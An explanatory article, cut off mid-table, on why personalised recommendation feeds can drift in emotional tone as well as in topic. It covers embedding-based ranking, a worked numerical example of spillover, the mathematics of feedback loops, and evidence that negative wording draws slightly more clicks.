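# Why a personalised feed can drift in emotional tone as well as in topic

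## What does it mean for a feed to drift in tone?

A personalised feed is a stream of posts or videos that software selects for one user. Its tone is the emotional character of its content, such as sad, angry, neutral or cheerful. Tone drift is a change over time in the feed's mix of tones.

Suppose a person opens a new account on a short-video app and likes a few cat videos. Several happen to be sad, such as one about an old cat's last visit to the vet and another about a stray that nobody adopts. Some weeks later the feed shows more cats, as the person hoped, but also more break-ups, hospital beds and funerals. *AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar case on TikTok, using software to like the videos. A like on a sad cat video could reflect a taste for cats, for sadness, or for both, and the like alone doesn't show which.

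### From a like to the next video

The recommender is the software that chooses which items a user sees next and in what order. Scoring a whole catalogue carefully every time somebody opens the app would take too long, so large platforms work in stages. A fast model picks some hundreds of candidate videos. A slower model then scores each candidate by predicting how the user would respond, and the app shows the ones with the highest scores. The user watches, likes, shares or swipes on, and these measured responses, which researchers call engagement, go into the user's profile. The fast model uses the updated profile to pick the next candidates. This creates a feedback loop in which recommendations shape the user's behaviour and that behaviour shapes the next recommendations.

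Much of what enters the profile is implicit feedback, which is behaviour the system treats as a preference although the user never stated one. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 active users of apps such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok) and found that people also produce these signals on purpose, such as by swiping quickly past a post they dislike. They describe a user who skips even videos she normally enjoys because her feed has become repetitive. A user can therefore skip a post because of its subject, because of its mood, or because they have seen enough like it that day, and the recommender receives the same signal each time.

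Covington and Adams (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, set out how YouTube chose its candidates at the time. They treated the next video as a classification problem with millions of classes, one per video. The probability that a user watches a given video is

$$P(w_t = i \mid U, C) = \frac{e^{v_i \cdot u}}{\sum_{j \in V} e^{v_j \cdot u}}$$

Here $w_t$ is the watch at time $t$, $i$ is one video, $V$ is the set of all videos and $j$ runs over that set. $U$ is the user and $C$ is the context, such as the device in use. The embedding $u$ is a list of numbers (256 in the published experiments) that represents the user and the context together, and each video $i$ has an embedding $v_i$ of the same length. The product $v_i \cdot u$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when the lists match well. The softmax takes the exponential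 of each score to make it positive, then divides by the sum of these exponentials so that the probabilities add up to one.

Modest differences in match strongly affect which videos the user is likely to see. For example, if the catalogue has only three videos, with products of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%.

The network computes $u$ from the user's history. In those experiments, it averaged the embeddings of up to 50 recent watches and, separately, up to 50 recent searches, combined these averages with facts such as region and age, and passed the result through several layers. If five of a user's last 50 videos were sad cat videos, those five make up a tenth of the watch average. The embeddings were learned from what people watched, with each completed video counted as a positive example. YouTube also had thumbs and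 surveys, but implicit feedback was orders of magnitude more plentiful. In such data, a person who finished a sad video and regretted it looks the same as one who loved it.

This is a form of collaborative filtering, which recommends to one user what people with similar behaviour engaged with. If people who finish sad cat videos also tend to finish other sad videos, training can give the two groups of videos similar embeddings, even though no engineer labels one entry of the list "cats" and another "sadness". A user's response to one group then raises the predicted probability of a response to the other.

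The formula covers only the choice of candidates. The Morning Paper's *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016) explains that YouTube then ranked them by expected watch time. Ranking by clicks promoted deceptive videos that people opened and then abandoned.

YouTube's system has changed since 2016, when its models had about a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and chose among millions of videos. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that YouTube now uses in production as a candidate generator for a catalogue of billions, and reports tests of versions with up to about 4.2 billion parameters. The model generates a short code for the video the user is likely to want next, instead of comparing two lists of numbers. The codes reflect a video's content, and training also pushes videos that people often watch together towards similar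 codes. Tone could therefore enter the codes through a video's content as well as through its audience's habits. *Tokens are All You Need* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that YouTube now uses such codes in ranking as well as in candidate generation. It measures success by "Online Satisfied Engagement", which combines long watch time with positive actions such as likes and saves, using a formula that YouTube does not disclose.

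X has published the core code of its For You feed, which draws candidates from accounts the user follows and from a wider pool, then ranks them by a weighted combination of predicted responses. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* lists fifteen such responses, including favourites, replies, dwell time, blocks, mutes and reports. None of them is an emotion, but a recommender of this type can still favour sad or angry posts if those posts get more of the responses that raise a post's ranking. The published code may not fully explain the feed, since Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* points out that the role of the company's Grok model in prioritising posts remains unclear. Outside researchers mostly treat these systems as black boxes, feeding in behaviour and recording what comes out.

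### Topic and tone as two axes

Le and colleagues give every video two scores from 0 to 1, one for how close it is to a chosen topic and one for tone, where 0 is happy and 1 is sad. If the topic is cats, a video of a kitten falling off a sofa scores near (1, 0), a cat's last visit to the vet near (1, 1), and a stranger's funeral near (0, 1). The videos in a feed can change on either score while staying the same on the other.

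Eating disorder videos show why tone matters as well as topic. A video about recovery and a video that encourages viewers to stay ill share a topic and some vocabulary, so a recommender that matched on topic alone could offer one to somebody who had responded to the other. Le and colleagues contrast recovery hashtags with hashtags that promote the illness, and they find similar pairs for self-harm, cyberbullying and other subjects.

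Their labels also show how easily the tone axis picks up a second meaning. In the hashtag pairs, "negative" is close to "harmful", but in the scoring it means "sad". One of their examples of negative eating-disorder content is a creator describing how hard recovery is without support from family and friends, which is sad and quite possibly helpful. Conversely, a cheerful clip that glamorises extreme thinness would score as happy. Tone describes a video's mood, so the number of sad videos doesn't show how many are dangerous.

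### Three claims that need different evidence

Someone who complains that an app has become depressing may mean that the feed is negative on average, that it has become more negative for them over time, or that the negativity has spread to subjects they never responded to. Each of these claims can be true without the one after it.

**The feed is negative on average.** This is a claim about the level of tone. To support it, a researcher needs a fair sample of what the feed serves, a trustworthy measure of tone, and a baseline for comparison, such as the platform's whole catalogue or the feed of a user who has expressed no preference. A snapshot is enough to support this claim, but it cannot show drift, because the feed may have been just as negative on the first day or may simply reflect a week of bad news.

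**The feed becomes more negative for one user.** Here the researcher needs repeated measurements of the same account, and a second account for comparison, since the platform as a whole can turn sadder or merrier in the meantime. The usual tool is the test account, which researchers run by hand or by software to see how a feed responds to set behaviour. A control account is a test account that expresses no preference and serves as the baseline. Habib and Nithyanand (2025), in *YouTube Recommendations Reinforce Negative Emotions*, combine the two in a regression:

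$$R = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{Depth} + \beta_2\,T + \beta_3\,(\text{Depth} \times T) + \epsilon$$

$R$ is how strongly the recommendations express the emotion under test, Depth is the number of steps the account has taken from one video to the next, and $T$ is 1 for accounts that pick videos by emotion and 0 for control accounts, which pick at random. The constant $\beta_0$ is the control accounts' starting level, and $\epsilon$ is the variation the other terms don't explain. $\beta_1$ measures any trend that affects all accounts, $\beta_2$ measures the gap between the groups at the start, and $\beta_3$ measures how much that gap widens with each step. If the score rises by 0.002 per video for control accounts and by 0.005 for the others, $\beta_3$ is 0.003. A feed can still change when $\beta_3$ is near zero. If it turned sad after a single like and then stayed equally sad, the change would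 show up almost entirely in $\beta_2$.

**The change reaches unrelated subjects.** This is spillover, and the overall tone of the feed is not enough to establish it. Suppose a feed of 100 videos has 10 about cats, half of them sad, and 90 about other subjects, a fifth of them sad. That makes 5 + 18 = 23 sad videos. The user likes some cat videos, and the feed shifts to 40 cat videos and 60 others, with the same proportion of sad videos in each group. There are now 20 + 12 = 32 sad videos, but the videos about other subjects are no sadder than before. Spillover would mean that the sad share of those 60 videos rose above a fifth. To test for it, researchers have to score the unrelated videos separately, again against a control. Habib and Nithyanand do this by having all their accounts request recommendations for the same fixed set of videos at intervals, whatever each account has been watching.

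The order of recommendations also matters, because twenty sad videos at the top of a list will reach more people than twenty at the bottom. Habib and Nithyanand therefore measure both how much emotional material the recommendations contain and how high it ranks. Two studies can reach different conclusions about drift because one measured the amount of emotional material and the other measured its position.

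### Measuring tone, and getting it wrong

The simplest way to measure tone is to count words. Habib and Nithyanand run video transcripts through LIWC, a dictionary program that counts words linked to anger or grievance, and VADER, which scores text as positive or negative by fixed rules. Anyone can repeat the count and get the same result. But a comedian's "I'm dying, this is killing me" counts as language about death, and deadpan sarcasm counts as praise. Habib and Nithyanand acknowledge that transcripts also leave out voice, images and music, but argue that the errors may cancel because test and control accounts go through the same procedure. The errors will cancel only if both groups receive similar kinds of video. If accounts that favour angry words receive more comedy or song lyrics than the controls, these errors will look like an effect.

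Text classifiers are models that assign a label to a whole passage and so can use some context. Le and colleagues use one that can score a label without training examples for it, and they feed it the video's written description together with an automatic transcript of the sound. They also checked it by hand on 126 videos, half of them about mental health. From the description alone it got the tone right 81% of the time. From the transcript alone the figure fell to 62%, and with both together it was 78%. They suspect music: the transcription software writes down the lyrics of whatever song is playing, and the lyrics may have nothing to do with the video. A happy clip with a heartbreak ballad behind it could easily count as sad. (The opposite problem exists as well, since a wordless piano piece can make a scene very sad and leave nothing in the transcript.)

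The errors in that check were lopsided, which matters more than the overall accuracy. With description and transcript together, the classifier caught 88% of the negative videos but recognised only 66% of the positive ones, marking about a third of the positive videos as negative. At those rates, if 30% of the videos in a feed were truly negative, the measured share would be far too high, at about 50%. If the true share then rose ten points to 40%, the measured share would rise only five or six points, to about 56%. A classifier like this can give a badly wrong estimate of how negative a feed is and still detect that one feed is more negative than another. The error rates on an ordinary feed may differ from those in this check, which used a small sample of videos from selected hashtags.

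The label is coarse. In that hand check, "negative" covers anger, yelling, sadness and violence, so a feed that shifted from sadness to anger would be scored the same. "Positive" includes pranks and awareness campaigns, and there is no neutral category.

Large language models can take in a longer context, and some also accept images and sound, so they are more likely to interpret irony and music correctly. Their scores can shift with the wording of the instruction or with a new version of the model, and a shift halfway through a study looks like drift in the feed. It is safer to keep the model version and the instruction the same, score the early and late videos in the same run, and check a sample by hand.

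Researchers check the other methods against human coders, who can watch the whole video with the sound on and recognise jokes. Coders are slow and disagree about borderline cases, so careful researchers use several and report how often they agree. They also don't tell the coders which account a video came from. In the *AutoLike* check, the researchers did the labelling themselves. Even a perfect coder records only the tone of a video and not its effect on the viewer, who may find a sad song comforting.

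## How can a response to one subject change the tone of everything else?

A feed can grow sadder even if the software has no category called "sad". A like on a sad video, such as one about a cat, could have this effect in three ways. The recommender may credit the like to the video's mood as well as its subject. It may bring in whatever else viewers of similar sad videos tend to watch. Or most videos on the subject may be sad, as with grief or break-ups, so more of them make the feed sadder. Only the first two can change the tone of videos on other subjects, because the third adds more videos on the same subject and leaves the others as they were.

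### Three routes to a sadder feed

The ambiguity of a like is easiest to see in the rule that updates the profile. A standard rule is

$$u_{\text{new}} = u + \eta\,\bigl(y - \sigma(u \cdot x)\bigr)\,x$$

Here $u$ is the user's profile, $x$ is the video's embedding, and $y$ is 1 if the user liked the video and 0 if not. The function $\sigma$ turns the match $u \cdot x$ into a predicted probability of a like, and $\eta$ sets the step size. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) bases its model of feedback loops on this rule. The bracket is the gap between what the user did and what the recommender predicted, a single number that multiplies every entry of $x$. If the embedding has one entry for cats and one for sadness, a sad cat video is (1, 1). Starting from a blank profile of (0, 0), the predicted probability is 0.5, and with $\eta = 0.4$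 a like moves the profile to (0.2, 0.2). Both entries rise equally, even if the user liked the video only for the cat.

A second like can resolve the ambiguity. If the user also likes a cheerful cat video, represented as (1, −1), the same rule moves the profile to (0.4, 0), which represents a taste for cats and none for sadness. The ambiguity lasts only if the user rarely sees cheerful cat videos or responds to them more weakly, and both can happen. Once these videos become rare in the feed, the recommender collects little evidence about whether the user would have liked them. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) recommends more varied content when the system is uncertain about a user, partly because variety makes learning easier.

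Other viewers' behaviour can bring sadness into the recommendations even if the user has no profile. Habib and Nithyanand explain that YouTube bases its recommendations for someone who is not signed in on the current video and the combined behaviour of earlier users. If many people watched a sad cat video during a bad week and then watched videos about break-ups, the next person to watch the cat video may be recommended the break-up videos too, even if that person isn't sad. The pattern could also come from a shared taste unrelated to mood. People who watch sad cat videos might also like slow piano music, and the piano videos might happen to be sad.

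Even if a recommender doesn't detect mood, the supply of videos on a subject can change a feed's tone. If a user asks for more videos about bereavement and most of those available are sad, the feed becomes sadder as its subject shifts, just as the earlier feed shifted towards cats.

### Do embeddings contain tone?

Sadness can spread from cats to other subjects only if sad videos on different subjects have something in common in the embedding. In *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems*, Göpfert, Haig and colleagues (2022) tested whether recommenders trained only on ratings learn attributes of this kind, such as "funny", "thought-provoking" and "violent", which they call soft attributes. They took a small set of films that users had tagged with such a word and searched the trained embedding for a direction that matched the tag. They hypothesised that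 a recommender will have learned attributes that help to predict the preferences of a broad range of users. They report that the directions captured what users meant by the words, and that a recommender could use them to respond to a request such as "less violent". They also allow for users disagreeing about which films are violent, as users surely do about which videos are sad.

Research on individual units inside recommenders supports the same conclusion. *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses an embedding so that only a few units are active for any one item. On film data, one unit responded strongly to horror films and another to children's films, although the recommender was trained only on which users had interacted with which films. People define horror largely by how it makes them feel,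 so the horror unit is fairly close to representing tone.

Finding such a unit doesn't prove that it affects what people see. Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026), in *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, tested this with data on Amazon fashion products. They trained a recommender that represented each product with 20 numbers, using records of which users had rated which products. They then found units associated with women's clothing, even though training used no category labels. Raising or lowering the activity of those units changed the balance between men's and women's products in the recommendations, while most of each list stayed the same.

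These researchers' results make it plausible that a short-video app's embedding encodes emotional tone, though none of them looked for sadness or anger in one. Göpfert and colleagues' hypothesis suggests that the embedding would encode tone when mood helps to predict what many people watch.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and does not describe any real app. A catalogue has four equally common kinds of video. Each has a topic value of +1 (cats) or −1 (anything else) and a tone value of +1 (sad) or −1 (cheerful). The user's profile has the same two values and starts at (0, 0). Each kind's share of the feed is proportional to $e^{u \cdot x}$, as in YouTube's 2016 formula, where $u$ is the user's profile and $x$ is the video's pair of values.

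In each round the user watches two cat videos and nothing else, with sad and cheerful ones watched in proportion to how often they appear. Each watched video adds 0.2 × its watch weight × its vector to the profile. The watch weight is 1.5 for sad videos and 1 for cheerful ones, as if the user watched the sad ones for 50% longer.

In the first round the feed is evenly split, so the user watches one cat video of each mood. The sad one adds 0.2 × 1.5 × (1, 1) = (0.3, 0.3), and the cheerful one adds 0.2 × 1 × (1, −1) = (0.2, −0.2). The new profile is (0.5, 0.1). In later rounds the numbers of sad and cheerful videos are averages, such as 1.1 sad and 0.9 cheerful.

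| After round | Profile (topic, tone) | Cats in the feed | Sad share of cat videos | Sad share of other videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | (0.50, 0.10) | 73% | 55% | 55% |
| 2 | (1.01, 0.25) | 88% | 62% | 62% |
| 3 | (1.53, 0.47) | 96% | 72% | 72% |
| 4 | (2.08, 0.79) | 98% | 83% | 83% |

The last two columns are identical, although the user never watched a video about anything but cats. The reason is that $e^{u \cdot x}$ splits into a factor for topic and a factor for tone. Within any one topic the topic factor is the same for sad and cheerful videos, so it cancels. If $m$ is the tone entry of the profile, the sad share is

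$$\frac{e^{m}}{e^{m} + e^{-m}}$$

for cats and for everything else. This is spillover in its purest form. (Habib and Nithyanand report a weaker effect of this general kind on YouTube.)

The table also shows that sad videos can become a larger share of the videos about other subjects even as their number falls. Sad videos about other subjects start at a quarter of the feed and end at little more than 1%, because cat videos have replaced nearly everything else. A real feed keeps mixing in other subjects, which would make the change in their tone easier to notice.

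The sad share rises faster each round, by 5, 7, 10 and then 11 percentage points. At first the only cause is the extra watch weight. By the fourth round, 72% of the cat videos on offer are sad, and more than half of that round's push towards sadness would remain even if the user gave both moods the same attention.

### When the drift grows, stops or never starts

With equal watch weights, the tone entry changes in each round by

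$$0.4 \tanh(m)$$

on average. The function tanh is close to $m$ when $m$ is small and levels off at 1 or −1 when it is large. If $m$ is exactly zero, nothing happens and the feed stays at 50% sad. But people watch whole videos, so there is a one in four chance that both cat videos in the first round are sad. That would set $m$ to 0.4 and the sad share to 69%, and from then on the average change is towards more sadness. There is the same chance that both are cheerful, in which case the feed heads the other way. The loop amplifies whatever tilt it gets and has no preference for sadness. In this example the preference comes from the watch weight. Whether people really do stay longer with sad or angry items is a separate, empirical question.

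Forgetting can keep a chance tilt from growing. If the profile loses a fixed fraction $f$ of its old value each round before the new videos count, a small tilt in the tone entry is multiplied by about $1.4 - f$ per round. The tilt therefore shrinks back to zero if the profile forgets at least 40%. If it forgets only 20%, the feed ends up about 98% sad or 98% cheerful, depending on chance in the early rounds. The 40% threshold depends on this example's step size, and with steps half as large, forgetting 20% a round would be enough.

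Forgetting doesn't cancel a steady pull toward sad videos, though. With their watch weight back at 1.5 and 40% forgetting each round, the sad share still climbs to about 94% before it levels off. Even with 80% forgetting, it settles at about 65%.

Comparing predictions with results limits the drift better. The profile in the example adds up what the user watched, while the update rule given earlier uses the prediction error. This makes a big difference for a user who doesn't care about mood. Say the profile has drifted to (1.5, 0.5) and the user likes 80% of cat videos, whether sad or cheerful. The recommender predicts an 88% chance of a like for a sad cat video and 73% for a cheerful one. The user likes sad ones less often than predicted and cheerful ones more often, and both errors push the tone entry back towards zero. This correction works only if some cheerful cat videos remain in the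 feed and the user's taste doesn't change.

If the embedding has no entry for tone, nothing in the example can make the videos on other subjects sadder. The feed fills up with cats, but half of the videos on every subject are sad in every round, however long the user lingers on the sad ones.

An uneven supply can have the same effect as the extra watch weight. If we replace cats with a subject where 80% of the videos are sad, keep the other subjects evenly split, and give both moods a weight of 1, most of what the user watches is sad because most of the available videos on that subject are sad. The tone entry rises to 0.24 after one round and 0.53 after two, and the sad share among *other* subjects goes from 50% to 62% to 74%. So if the recommender represents tone, a mostly sad supply in one subject also affects the others. For example, somebody who wants practical advice about a divorce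 can end up with sadder cooking videos.

### What the theory of feedback loops adds

Several groups have studied such loops mathematically. Their models describe interests and opinions rather than mood, but a taste for sad videos can stand in for these. The models differ mainly in their assumptions about the user, and most of their conclusions depend on those assumptions.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, assume that a person's interest in an item changes each time the item appears. If $\mu_t$ is the list of a user's interests at time $t$, they call the process weakly degenerate if the distance between $\mu_t$ and the starting point $\mu_0$ exceeds every limit at some time or other, with probability one. It is strongly degenerate if the distance goes to infinity and so never comes back for good. (An infinite interest isn't meant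 literally. On a scale with fixed ends, the result means that the interest approaches the ends.)

Their conditions are mild. Weak degeneracy requires, roughly, a threshold above which interest always has some chance of rising and below which it always has some chance of falling. Strong degeneracy also requires that single steps have a maximum size and that, far from the threshold, the average step leads further away by at least some fixed amount. In the simplest case, where the change is linear,

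$$\mu_{t+1} = (1 + k)\,\mu_t + c$$

with constants $k$ and $c$. If $k$ is positive, interest grows exponentially unless it starts exactly at the balance point. If $k$ lies between −2 and 0, it settles at $-c/k$. The 40% threshold in the worked example is a case of this. Near a neutral tone, $k$ is 0.4 without forgetting and $0.4 - f$ with it.

Jiang and colleagues then simulated recommenders that showed a user five items at a time from a pool of 100, over 5,000 steps. Every strategy except random choice soon narrowed the feed to the five items with the strongest positive reinforcement. Random choice also led to degeneration, but much more slowly. Adding a little noise to an accurate recommender made degeneration worse, because it helped the recommender happen upon the items the user would take to fastest. Larger amounts of noise slowed degeneration. The best remedies were constant random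 exploration and a pool that grows at least in proportion to time, so that no item needs to appear for ever.

That last remedy may help less with tone. Video apps keep adding new videos, but the range of moods stays the same. If the user's interest attaches to sadness in general, each new sad video adds to that interest. The model can't be used to test this because it treats items as independent, so a response to one has no bearing on interest in another. Jiang and colleagues name this as a limitation. Their theorems can therefore describe a growing taste for sadness, but not how it spread from videos about cats to videos about funerals.

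Kalimeris and colleagues criticise the independence assumption and replace it with embeddings. Their recommender scores each item by $u \cdot x$ and shows it with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta\, u \cdot x}$, where a larger $\beta$ concentrates the feed on the top scores. The worked example uses the same rule with $\beta = 1$. Their main assumption is that users drift slightly in the direction of their existing taste. A user likes an item with a positive score a little more often than the recommender predicts, and an item with a negative score a little less often. The extra amount follows the function

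$$r(s) = K s\, e^{-s^2}$$

scaled by how sensitive the user is, where $s$ is the score and $K$ is a constant. It is largest for moderate scores and fades for strong ones, since people with firm views have little room to move.

Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, under this assumption and with a catalogue that varies in every dimension of the embedding, the average updates stop only at a profile of all zeros. This point is unstable, because any other profile gets longer in every round. If the features are also suitably uncorrelated, every nonzero score keeps its sign and moves further from zero. Applied to tone, this means that a faint lean towards sad videos would become a strong one.

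This proof depends on the user's drift. If the drift is zero, the recommender's predictions are already right and the average update is zero, whatever the profile. So the theorem shows that an accurate recommender and a slightly suggestible user have no stable equilibrium, but not that a recommender will change the feed of somebody whose tastes are fixed. It is unclear whether people are suggestible in this way about mood. A person who has watched ten sad videos may be readier for an eleventh, or may be sick of them. If they are sick of them, the drift has the opposite sign and the argument for amplification fails. One user in the Xiaohongshu and Douyin interviews had tired of repetition in this way, and skipped even her favourite kind of video.

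The simulations by Kalimeris and colleagues bear more directly on spillover. In one, at most 1% of 100,000 items belonged to a rare type, and the simulated users started with a taste that matched it. Their chance of seeing the rare type kept rising, even when it made up only 0.1% of the catalogue. Ordinary items that resembled the users' initial taste became prominent early, and the paper describes these as a "bridge" to the rare ones. A sad cat video could link cats to grief in this way. Smaller or shrinking update steps weakened the effect.

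They also ran an experiment on Facebook's video recommender, with 37,000 users in each group for three weeks. The users' feeds had contained a large share of videos with borderline nudity, and the treatment cut the scores of such videos to a tenth. Treated users saw fewer of them, and overall interactions rose by up to 2%. This suggests that the concentrated feed had not been the most engaging one available. The experiment doesn't test the theory itself, because it did not measure whether anybody's taste had drifted.

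In Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, the user has an anchor. The model has one user, one issue and news articles that take a position $p$ of +1 or −1. The user's opinion $o$ lies between −1 and 1 and follows

$$o(t+1) = \alpha\, o(0) + \beta\, o(t) + \gamma\, p(t)$$

where the three weights add up to one. (The $\beta$ here is the weight of the current opinion.) The first term keeps pulling the user back to the initial opinion. The user clicks on an article with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\, o\,p$, so agreement makes a click more likely. The recommender counts clicks and shows the more successful position most of the time, and the other one with a small probability $\epsilon$.

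The anchor keeps a reader's opinion from drifting all the way to an extreme, but readers who start with the same opinion can still end up far apart. Rossi and colleagues find that one position comes to dominate nearly every simulated history. In one of their settings, the weights are 0.15, 0.70 and 0.15, the initial opinion is 0.30 and $\epsilon$ is 5%. Their formulas give a long-run average opinion of 0.60 if positive articles dominate and −0.30 if negative ones do. With a random mix of articles, the average would be 0.15. A mildly favourable reader can therefore become twice as favourable or mildly hostile, depending partly on which articles happened to get the first clicks.

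In the same setting of their model, if positive articles dominate, the user clicks on about 77% of articles, compared with 50% under random choice. Adding randomness by raising $\epsilon$ from 5% to 20% lowers the opinion from 0.60 to 0.45 and the click rate to about 64%. A platform that reduced the distortion this way would therefore lose clicks. The Facebook experiment found no such loss, but it targeted one type of video and left the rest of the ranking alone.

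Rossi and colleagues assume that even an article the user doesn't click on affects the user's opinion, as a headline might. They made this assumption so that the user's preference for agreeable news could affect opinions only through the recommender. The assumption is somewhat plausible for mood, since a few seconds of a sad video may be enough to register. But their recommender uses no information about other users and handles only one issue, so their model, like that of Jiang and colleagues, can't be used to study spillover between subjects.

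### Users who resist

Unlike the users in these models, those in Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) notice what is happening to them. In this model, a recommendation moves the user's opinion only if the user clicks on it. If the user refuses it, the opinion moves back towards where it started. Users value both clicking and staying close to their original opinion.

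In one modelled setting, a user's opinion starts at −1, the platform always recommends content at +1, and the outcome depends on the user's clicking habits. A user who always clicks ends up at about 0.38, on the other side of the issue. One who steadily clicks less and eventually stops returns to −1, but no longer gets anything from the platform. A third user cuts back only when the drift exceeds a set tolerance, and can stay within that tolerance while still clicking sometimes. Which habit is best depends on how much the user cares about not changing. For somebody who cares mostly about the content, always clicking can be the better choice.

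*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), by the same two researchers, adds friends and random clicking. One user now resists by becoming less likely to click each time their opinion drifts too far, while everyone else clicks on everything. If constant clicking would push this user's opinion further than they tolerate, their probability of clicking falls to zero in the long run, so they in effect leave. Their opinion still doesn't return all the way, because friends who follow the recommendations pass on some of the recommendations' influence.

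The mathematical results in both papers apply to a platform that always shows the same content, whatever the user does. This probably makes resistance look harder than it is on a feed that adapts. In the worked example, a user whose feed has reached 83% sad could start skipping every sad cat video and watching two cheerful ones per round. The sad share would fall to 69% after one round and 50% after two. But the user would have to notice the change in tone and find those cheerful videos in a feed where only one in six is cheerful.

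### Why no one need intend the drift

In the worked example, nobody decided that the feed should be sad. The user liked cats, the update rule recorded what the user watched, and the ranking rule showed more of what matched. The ranking rule did not account for anything beyond the next round, and it had no term for the user's mood.

A recommender that planned ahead would add a different danger. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) argues that a recommender trained to maximise engagement over a long period has an incentive to change people's preferences, because a user with more predictable tastes may be easier to please later. The paper points out that short-sighted recommenders, a proposed remedy, can also cause systematic, unwanted shifts. In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, an "oracle" recommender shows users the items that currently interest them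 most, without planning to influence them, and their interests still narrow to a handful of items.

A user's profile can change even when the user doesn't. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) tracks the mix of film genres in simulated user profiles as recommendations feed back into them. Over repeated rounds, the system's representation of a user's taste moves away from the initial one. The main cause in that study is a bias towards popular items, which has nothing to do with the individual user. If sad videos were popular on a platform, the same process could shift many profiles towards them at once.

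## Why would the pull be towards sadness or anger?

A feedback loop amplifies a cheerful tilt as readily as a sad one, so something else must set the direction. People might respond more to sad or angry items whatever their mood, which would tilt everyone's feed a little. Or people in a low mood might choose gloomier items that then keep their mood low, which would tilt some feeds a lot and leave others unchanged. Most of the evidence on the first explanation comes from headlines and tweets rather than videos, so applying it to a video feed takes some inference.

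### Negative words earn a few more clicks

In the 2010s the American website Upworthy, famous for click-bait, tested its headlines on visitors. Editors wrote many headlines for each story, picked the most promising, and randomly assigned which one each visitor saw. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these tests from between January 2013 and April 2015, leaving out any with only one distinct headline. The tests included 53,699 headlines and about 2.8 million clicks. All the headlines in a test led to the same story, so differences in clicks came from the wording, which makes the data unusually good for separating tone from topic.

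In relative terms, each extra negative word in a headline of average length (about 15 words) raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by about 1.0%. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one more negative word would raise clicks per 10,000 views from about 139 to 142. Other features of a headline can matter far more. In one test, four headlines about a little girl's response to some cartoons all contained a negative word, but their click rates ranged from 0.66% to 1.10%.

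Like other word counts, this one ignores context. For example, it scored a swear word in a jokey headline about cannabis as negative. But Robertson and colleagues got similar results with two other dictionaries, so the small overall effect is probably real.

The results for particular emotions are more mixed. When the share of sad words rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much headlines typically differ), the odds of a click rose by 0.7%, while for joyful words they fell by 0.9%. The researchers had expected fear and anger to attract clicks too, but fear reduced the odds by 0.7%, and the result for anger was inconclusive. In a more exploratory analysis, blends of emotions such as outrage were associated with more clicks. The experiment therefore supports a slight pull towards sadness but provides little evidence about plain anger.

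Upworthy presented itself as a source of positive news, and its headlines contained slightly more positive words than negative ones. Its readers still clicked slightly more on headlines with negative wording. The data include only the total clicks for each headline, so they can't show whether readers enjoyed the negative wording or felt worse afterwards.

A 2.3% advantage is small next to the 50% extra watch time in the earlier worked example. In that example, chance in the first few rounds would outweigh a 2.3% advantage for any single user. Across millions of users, the advantage could still make somewhat more feeds turn sad than cheerful.

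### Why sadness can gain views without gaining shares

Sharing seems to follow different rules. In *What Makes Online Content Viral?* (2012), Berger and Milkman examined which New York Times articles made the most-emailed list. Positive articles did better than negative ones overall. Articles that evoked awe, anger or anxiety were also more likely to make the list, and sad ones were less likely. Berger and Milkman attribute the differences between these emotions to arousal. Awe and anger stir people up and make them want to do something, such as send the article to a friend, while sadness tends to make people less active.

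Later work doesn't all agree. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* reports the opposite of the email result. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* reviews a literature that was already divided. For instance, people on Twitter write more about happy things than unhappy ones, yet bad events get more mental processing and stay longer in memory. The audience may explain part of the disagreement, because an email to a friend and a public post serve different purposes.

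Robertson and colleagues suggest a related reason why their results for fear and anger differ from those of studies on sharing. Clicking is private, whereas people use public sharing to manage their reputation or show which group they belong to. Someone might watch a video about a dying parent to the end, alone and in tears, but never share it. A recommender that learns from watch time would count this as a success, while one that learns mainly from shares would get no signal from it.

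How much this matters depends on the ranking formula. Suppose a platform scores a video as

$$\text{score} = \text{fraction watched} + w \times \text{chance of a share}$$

where $w$ is the number of full views that one share is worth. Say people watch 80% of a typical sad video and share it 1% of the time, and watch 65% of a cheerful one and share it 4% of the time. (The numbers are invented.) If $w$ is 2, the sad video scores 0.82 and the cheerful one 0.73. If $w$ is 10, the scores are 0.90 and 1.05, and the cheerful video wins. The two tie when $w$ is 5. The same audience, with exactly the same tastes, could therefore get a sadder or a happier feed because an engineer changed one weight.

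This argument has a gap, because people click on a sad headline to start reading, but watch time depends on whether they stay. They may plausibly stay with a sad story to find out how it ends, but the Upworthy data can't show whether they do. They may also swipe away from a video because it is upsetting.

### What Twitter's ranking selected

The headline tests show what people respond to but involve no personalised ranking. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) examined a working recommender, the engagement-based ranking on Twitter (now X). In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown them and hid those tweets from view. As a baseline, the researchers also collected the ten most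 recent tweets from accounts each user followed. Users then read all of these tweets in random order and reported which emotions they thought each author was expressing, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

| Emotion | In the tweets, according to readers | In the readers themselves |
|---|---|---|
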